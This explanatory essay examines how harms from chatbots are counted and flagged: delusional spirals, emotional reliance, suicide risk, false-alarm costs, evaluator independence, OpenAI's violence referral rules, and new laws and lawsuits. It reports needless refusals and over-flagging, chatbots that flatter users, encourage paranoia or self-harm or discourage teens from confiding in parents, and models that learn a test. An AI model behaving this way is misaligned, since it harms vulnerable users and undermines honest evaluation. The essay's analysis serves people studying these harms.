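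Keeping some test cases away from the people who train a chatbot makes it easier to detect whether the chatbot has learned the test. If it improves on the familiar cases but not on the unseen ones, it probably has. For one set of tests on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took half the attacks from an attacker model that it had not used to produce training data.

The most damaging revisions hide a bad trend. Suppose delusional spirals rise from 100 to 150 cases while flattery falls from 1,000 to 900. If no case counts as both, an organisation that merges the two categories can report a fall from 1,100 to 1,050. Both totals are correct, but a reader who sees only them won't learn that the more dangerous harm grew by half.

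Outsiders often can't tell a revision like that from an honest one. In July 2026, OpenAI said that changes to its simulation method had made it infeasible to check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 fairly against what happened. In September, it removed a comparison chart from the Astra card to reduce confusion. OpenAI disclosed both changes, and nothing suggests that either was meant to hide a problem. But a company could use the same kinds of changes to hide a missed forecast or an inconvenient chart.

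An organisation can make its good faith easier to check by announcing a change before it sees the figures the change will affect, and by publishing the old and new counts side by side for at least one period. It should be especially open when it loosens a criterion. The Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, but only if OpenAI acknowledges the change publicly, stays more protective than the rival and judges that overall risk won't meaningfully increase. A company that stops counting some kinds of emotional reliance could likewise commit to saying so and to reporting how many people the old criterion would have flagged.

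## Who decides, and what over-flagging costs

A company that promises to announce when it loosens a criterion still decides whether to loosen it, and that decision can change a count more than most improvements to a model. The medical reference service epocrates describes a study that used the same classifier to apply two definitions of a mental health conversation to the same 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. About 1,300 conversations (0.21%) qualified when the definition required an identifiable real person seeking help for a psychological problem, and about 30,400 (4.90%) qualified when any mental health content was enough.

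Developers have the strongest practical claim to set the criteria because they have access to the conversations and can change the model, but they also profit from it. Clinicians know what mania looks like and what tends to follow, but they mostly meet people who are already ill, and the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues held consistently different standards. Users know what a conversation replaced in their lives. Families often see the damage first, and according to a California Senate press release, bereaved parents helped shape the state's newest chatbot law. But families have less reason to know about the people a chatbot helped.

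Independent evaluators can run the same test on competing products, which a developer can't do with its own logs. Legislators and courts can force a company to act, though they usually start from cases where someone has already been harmed.

These claims conflict less than they seem to, because writing a criterion involves several kinds of decisions. A psychiatrist has the clinical expertise to judge whether sleeplessness and grand plans together suggest mania, but has no special authority on how much privacy a person should give up so that someone can check.

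### Letting users say what harmed them

Cha, in a position paper from August 2026, argues that people who audit personalised AI systems tend to make three mistaken assumptions:

- Auditors can specify harm outside real use. They usually test a system that has no memory of the user, so they miss behaviour that appears only as the system adapts to someone.
- Members of a group agree about what harms them. In fact, two people of the same race and sex may read one reply as thoughtful and as insulting, and a difference in income may divide them further.
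- Harm stays the same. Someone may enjoy food suggestions based on her culture and later come to see them as a stereotype, even if the suggestions haven't changed.

The argument covers harms that users can recognise and report themselves. It leaves out slurs and other content that nearly everyone considers harmful.

Cha would instead let users mark the moment when a reply felt wrong and, if they want, explain why. The mark would affect that user's later conversations. Users could also read descriptions of harm by people with similar experiences, then adopt, edit or reject them, so that nobody has to explain everything from scratch. Cha doubts that a system could learn each user's sensitivities silently. People whose views differ from the system's defaults would have to keep correcting it, and would reveal more about themselves in the process than people whose views match.

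An organisation that relied only on such marks couldn't compare users, months or models. If 4% of users mark a reply in March and 6% do in June, the replies may have got worse, or a designer may have made the button bigger. Cha concedes that disagreement and change over time "resist clean measurement". The machinist's case is a bigger problem, because in his fifth week he would have marked nothing, except perhaps a reply that questioned his battery.

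The organisation can keep a fixed criterion for its counts and collect users' marks alongside it. Here is an invented result for 1,000 conversations.

| | User objected | User did not object |
|---|---|---|
| Raters counted a case | 20 | 60 |
| Raters did not | 40 | 880 |

The rate under the fixed criterion is 8%, which the organisation can compare with last month's. The 40 conversations that only users objected to are the best place to look for harms that the criteria miss. The 60 that only raters counted are harder to interpret, because some involve people like the machinist and others involve people whom the criterion misjudged. Asking those users again two months later would help to tell the two groups apart. Cha's argument is therefore good advice on where to find new criteria, but an organisation still needs shared criteria to count harms.

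### What a false alarm costs

When a harm is rare, false alarms can outnumber correct flags even if the judge is accurate. Some false alarms do little damage, as when a nurse who asks about a lethal dose sees a helpline number and ignores it. Other false alarms interrupt conversations that matter to the user. In September 2025, OpenAI began switching ChatGPT to a different model partway through some emotional conversations, and users complained that the tone changed just as they were talking about something personal.

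If a flag leads to human review, a stranger may read about an affair or an illness that the user has told nobody else about. Over-flagging can also lead a chatbot to treat adults as patients. For example, it may suggest therapy to a man who wants help with a cover letter and mentions that he has felt low since he lost his job. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* advises researchers to count both harmful replies and needless refusals as failures. A test that counts only harmful replies would give a perfect score to a chatbot that refused to discuss feelings at all.

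Religious and cultural beliefs are easy to mistake for illness. Psychiatrists have traditionally not called a belief a delusion if it is ordinary in the person's culture. A chatbot that receives the message "God told me to leave my job" often has no information about the user's church, where such statements may be ordinary. It could ask about this, but then people with unfamiliar beliefs would have to disclose more than others to get the same treatment, the unfairness that Cha describes.

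The most serious risk of over-flagging is that people in distress may stop confiding. Suppose that 1,000 people a week tell a chatbot they are thinking of suicide, and 10% of them go on to contact someone who can help. The company starts alerting relatives, which raises the share to 12%. If everyone kept confiding, 20 more people a week would get help. But if a quarter of them stop mentioning suicide and get no help as a result, the total falls from 100 to 90. The company's count of suicidal users would also fall, from 1,000 to 750, which might look like a success. With these invented figures, the alerts do more good than harm only if fewer than a sixth of the users stop mentioning suicide. A company would struggle to measure that share, because it has no record of what users decide not to say.

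A simple formula shows how these costs affect when to act. Acting on a flag is worthwhile if the chance that the flag is correct is higher than

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + benefit of acting on a true case).

The table applies it to four responses, with invented costs and benefits in arbitrary units.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Benefit in a true case | Act if the chance exceeds |
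|---|---|---|---|
| Show a helpline number | 1 | 49 | 2% |
| Have a person read the conversation | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Tell a relative | 50 | 150 | 25% |
| Call the police | 300 | 300 | 50% |

A company should therefore not let one flag trigger every response. Clinicians can help estimate the benefits, but they can't look up how much it harms someone to have a stranger read their chats. A gay teenager whose parents would throw him out if they knew would rate the harm of telling his parents far above 50. Users have the best claim to set the values in this column.

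### The case for leaving adults to choose

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. So many users protested that the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days. Some protesters said they had lost a friend, and others missed a good writing partner. Users protested again when OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but on a service as large as ChatGPT, that can mean hundreds of thousands of people.

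There is a serious argument against treating attachment to a chatbot as a symptom. Adults may drink, join a silent religious order or stay with a partner all their friends dislike without having to prove that it's good for them. A woman kept at home by illness may know exactly what GPT-4o is and prefer its company to being alone. If OpenAI treats her attachment as a symptom, she can't defend herself, because even her contentment counts as evidence of a problem. OpenAI is not her doctor and has never examined her. The trials that assigned people to use chatbots also gave little evidence that attachment harms them.

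This argument is strongest for emotional reliance, where the user bears most of the risk and the harm is uncertain. It is weaker when other people are harmed, such as the children of a man who spends the family's savings on lithium cells.

Some users can't judge their own state at the time, and this is the usual argument for overriding their judgement. People entering a manic episode, for example, often feel unusually well and see no need for help. Sharma and colleagues also found that a thumbs up doesn't show that a conversation was good for the user. But this argument justifies overriding only people whose judgement is impaired, and a company can't reliably tell them from people who disagree with its criteria.

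People can partly solve this by deciding in advance. Some psychiatric patients write instructions for their own future care while they are well. A chatbot could let a user arrange for it to switch off its memory and message her sister if she talks to it past 3 a.m. four nights in a row. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) announced a related feature that lets adults name a trusted contact whom the company can notify if the user may need support.

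Advance choices won't protect most people who have never been ill, because these people have little reason to make them. In the Vanderbilt records, 17 of the 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode. The default settings matter most for such people. A reasonable default is to use mild responses that the user can dismiss and reserve intrusive ones for people who have agreed to them or are in grave danger.

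People who have recovered from a delusional spiral are well placed to say what they would have wanted. Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Know More About How AI Is Affecting Mental Health* describes interviews with nine of them, which is a small start.

### When engagement earns money

A strict criterion for emotional reliance would flag some of a developer's most loyal customers, so the developer has a reason to prefer a loose one, especially if it measures success by how often people return, as OpenAI did in early 2025. The incentive depends on how the company makes money. A flat-fee subscriber who chats for hours every day costs more in computing than one who asks a question a week, so the company gains more from keeping the subscription than from lengthening the chats. Longer chats can bring in money directly if the company shows ads, which OpenAI began testing in ChatGPT in February 2026.

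Fear of lawsuits has the opposite effect. If a company can be liable for missing a suicidal user but faces no penalty for a needless warning, it will warn too often. It counts its own legal risk in the formula but leaves out the user's loss of privacy. So the same developer could be too relaxed about attachment and too quick to interrupt a conversation about grief.

### What outside access changes

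Outsiders have no subscription revenue to protect, but they can see only what the company lets them see. For Transluce's mental health test, the companies scanned a week of their users' chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns instead of the conversations, according to Fried and Mills (2026), in *AI safety gaps*. Transluce has published a dataset drawn from this information and disclosed the conditions it worked under, so anyone can now compare its simulated users with a description of real ones. But outsiders have to trust that the companies scanned for the right things.

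Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, updated in November 2026, rules out funding that gives a donor editorial control. Transluce holds no shares in AI developers, and it bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems. As of that update, it had carried out no paid evaluations and received no money from the companies themselves. In 2025, however, 32% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Getting 38% of its revenue from people at two companies it tests gives Transluce a reason to stay on good terms with them. Transluce publishes the percentages, so readers can take that into account.

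Access can also limit what an evaluator publishes. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce usually tells a developer about a security hole first and waits no more than 60 days before going public. For behavioural flaws, including sycophancy and mental health problems, it decides case by case whether to give advance notice. One consideration is whether publicity would help people choose a safer product. But a confidentiality agreement that Transluce signs in return for special access can override these practices.

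Some evaluators now work inside AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, would have employee-like access and publish its results. In November, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described six weeks of on-site work reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviours such as deception and manipulation. Reviewing the tests themselves is closer to what is needed for interaction harms, because evaluators can ask whether a test measures the right thing as well as how a model scores on it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's agreements but noted that they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

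Companies can also shut out researchers who work without an agreement. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that companies often block safety research through their terms of service or suspend researchers who report flaws, and it calls for legal protection for good-faith research. This is a particular problem for research on interaction harms, because a tester who spends three weeks posing as a suicidal teenager looks just like an account the company ought to flag.

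### OpenAI's threshold for violence

OpenAI's rules for signs of planned violence, published in April 2026, show how a company can match its response to the strength of the evidence.

1. Automated systems flag an account or conversation.
2. A trained reviewer reads it in context, including the surrounding conversation and relevant behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation that leads to a ban, or pass the case on.
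3. For a small number of cases that suggest serious harm, investigators assess the overall risk using structured criteria.
4. If there is an "imminent and credible" risk to other people, OpenAI tells the police.

Each step removes false alarms, but people have to read harmless conversations to do it, and they may miss real plans. Suppose the automated systems flag 10,000 conversations, of which 100 involve a real plan. Reviewers pass on 90 of the 100 and 5% of the rest, which makes 585 cases, of which 15% are real. Investigators refer 80 of the 90 real cases and 20 of the others to the police, so 80% of the referrals are correct. But OpenAI has missed 20 real plans, and its reviewers have read 9,900 harmless conversations.

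The wording of the last threshold matters a great deal. OpenAI has acknowledged that in June 2025 it banned the account of a person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. It had considered telling the police but decided the case didn't meet its threshold. The April rules make the criteria for referral flexible, because a user may be dangerous without naming a target, a weapon or a time.

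Flexible criteria let experienced staff act on a pattern that a checklist would miss. They also make it harder to check whether two reviewers would treat the same user alike, and criteria drift could move the threshold without anyone deciding to. When OpenAI published the rules, it gave no figures for how many conversations human reviewers read, how many accounts it banned or how many referrals were mistaken. Users can appeal a ban, but someone whose conversation a reviewer read and dismissed has no decision to appeal and probably never learns that it was read.

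OpenAI treats danger to the user differently. ChatGPT directs people at risk of self-harm to local crisis services and, in the most serious cases, to emergency help. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can't read the conversations, but OpenAI may notify them if its systems and reviewers detect acute distress. It shares only the information parents need to keep the child safe.

### What the law requires

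California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which it defines broadly as systems that can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions, with several exemptions. Operators must have and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. They must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know are minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

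From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. This number will be hard to interpret because it rises if more users are in danger, if detection improves, or if the chatbot gives a helpline number to more users who don't need one, such as someone who writes that a deadline is killing them. An earlier version of the bill required audits by third parties, who might have been able to tell which of these caused a rise. Lawmakers replaced the audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some support as a result, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

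On September 10, 2026, Governor Newsom signed a second law, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that it sets time limits for minors and requires safety plans and built-in mental health resources. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, the operator must alert the child's parents and could be liable for failing to act. OpenAI supported the law. If operators face a penalty for missed alerts but not for needless ones, they will tend to set the threshold low, and some children will learn not to mention how they feel.

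New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and to notify users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours, that they aren't talking to a person. Unlike California's break reminder, New York's notice goes to adults as well as minors.

The EU's AI Act is broader. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The manipulation ban covers techniques that distort behaviour even if that wasn't the aim, but it also describes them as "purposefully manipulative". Lawyers could disagree about whether that phrase fits a chatbot that flatters people because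 they rated flattery highly. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation among the risks that makers of the most capable models should assess.

China's internet regulator proposed more intrusive duties in draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025. Providers would have to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, and intervene when they found extreme emotion or addiction. A person would take over the conversation if a user threatened suicide, and users would get a reminder after two hours of continuous use. The draft comes closest to a legal criterion for emotional reliance, but it would also require companies to monitor every user's feelings.

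The American laws mostly rely on easily observed signs, such as age, hours of use and mentions of suicide. None of these would have identified the machinist, who is an adult and never threatened to hurt himself.

### The states' lawsuits

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts, accusing it of breaking consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves. Arizona alleges that it encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, friends or the authorities.

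According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states also argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust by being agreeable and engaging, then abused that trust. Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September.

OpenAI answered that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and work with outside experts, and said it wants rules for the whole industry instead of one company. It also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average. A few teenagers could still be seriously harmed even if the average is that low. For example, if 99 teenagers use ChatGPT for 10 minutes a day and one uses it for eight hours, the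 average is 14.7 minutes.

Because the states are suing under consumer protection law, much of their case concerns what OpenAI told people about ChatGPT's safety. They may be able to win that part without proving how much a chatbot contributed to any one person's illness, which researchers can't yet establish. But a ruling that OpenAI overstated ChatGPT's safety wouldn't settle where the company should set a threshold.

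A legal settlement might set the criteria. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, then urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. If the chatbot suits end the same way, lawyers for the states and OpenAI could write criteria that other companies copy, without having to consult the users whose conversations those criteria would interrupt.
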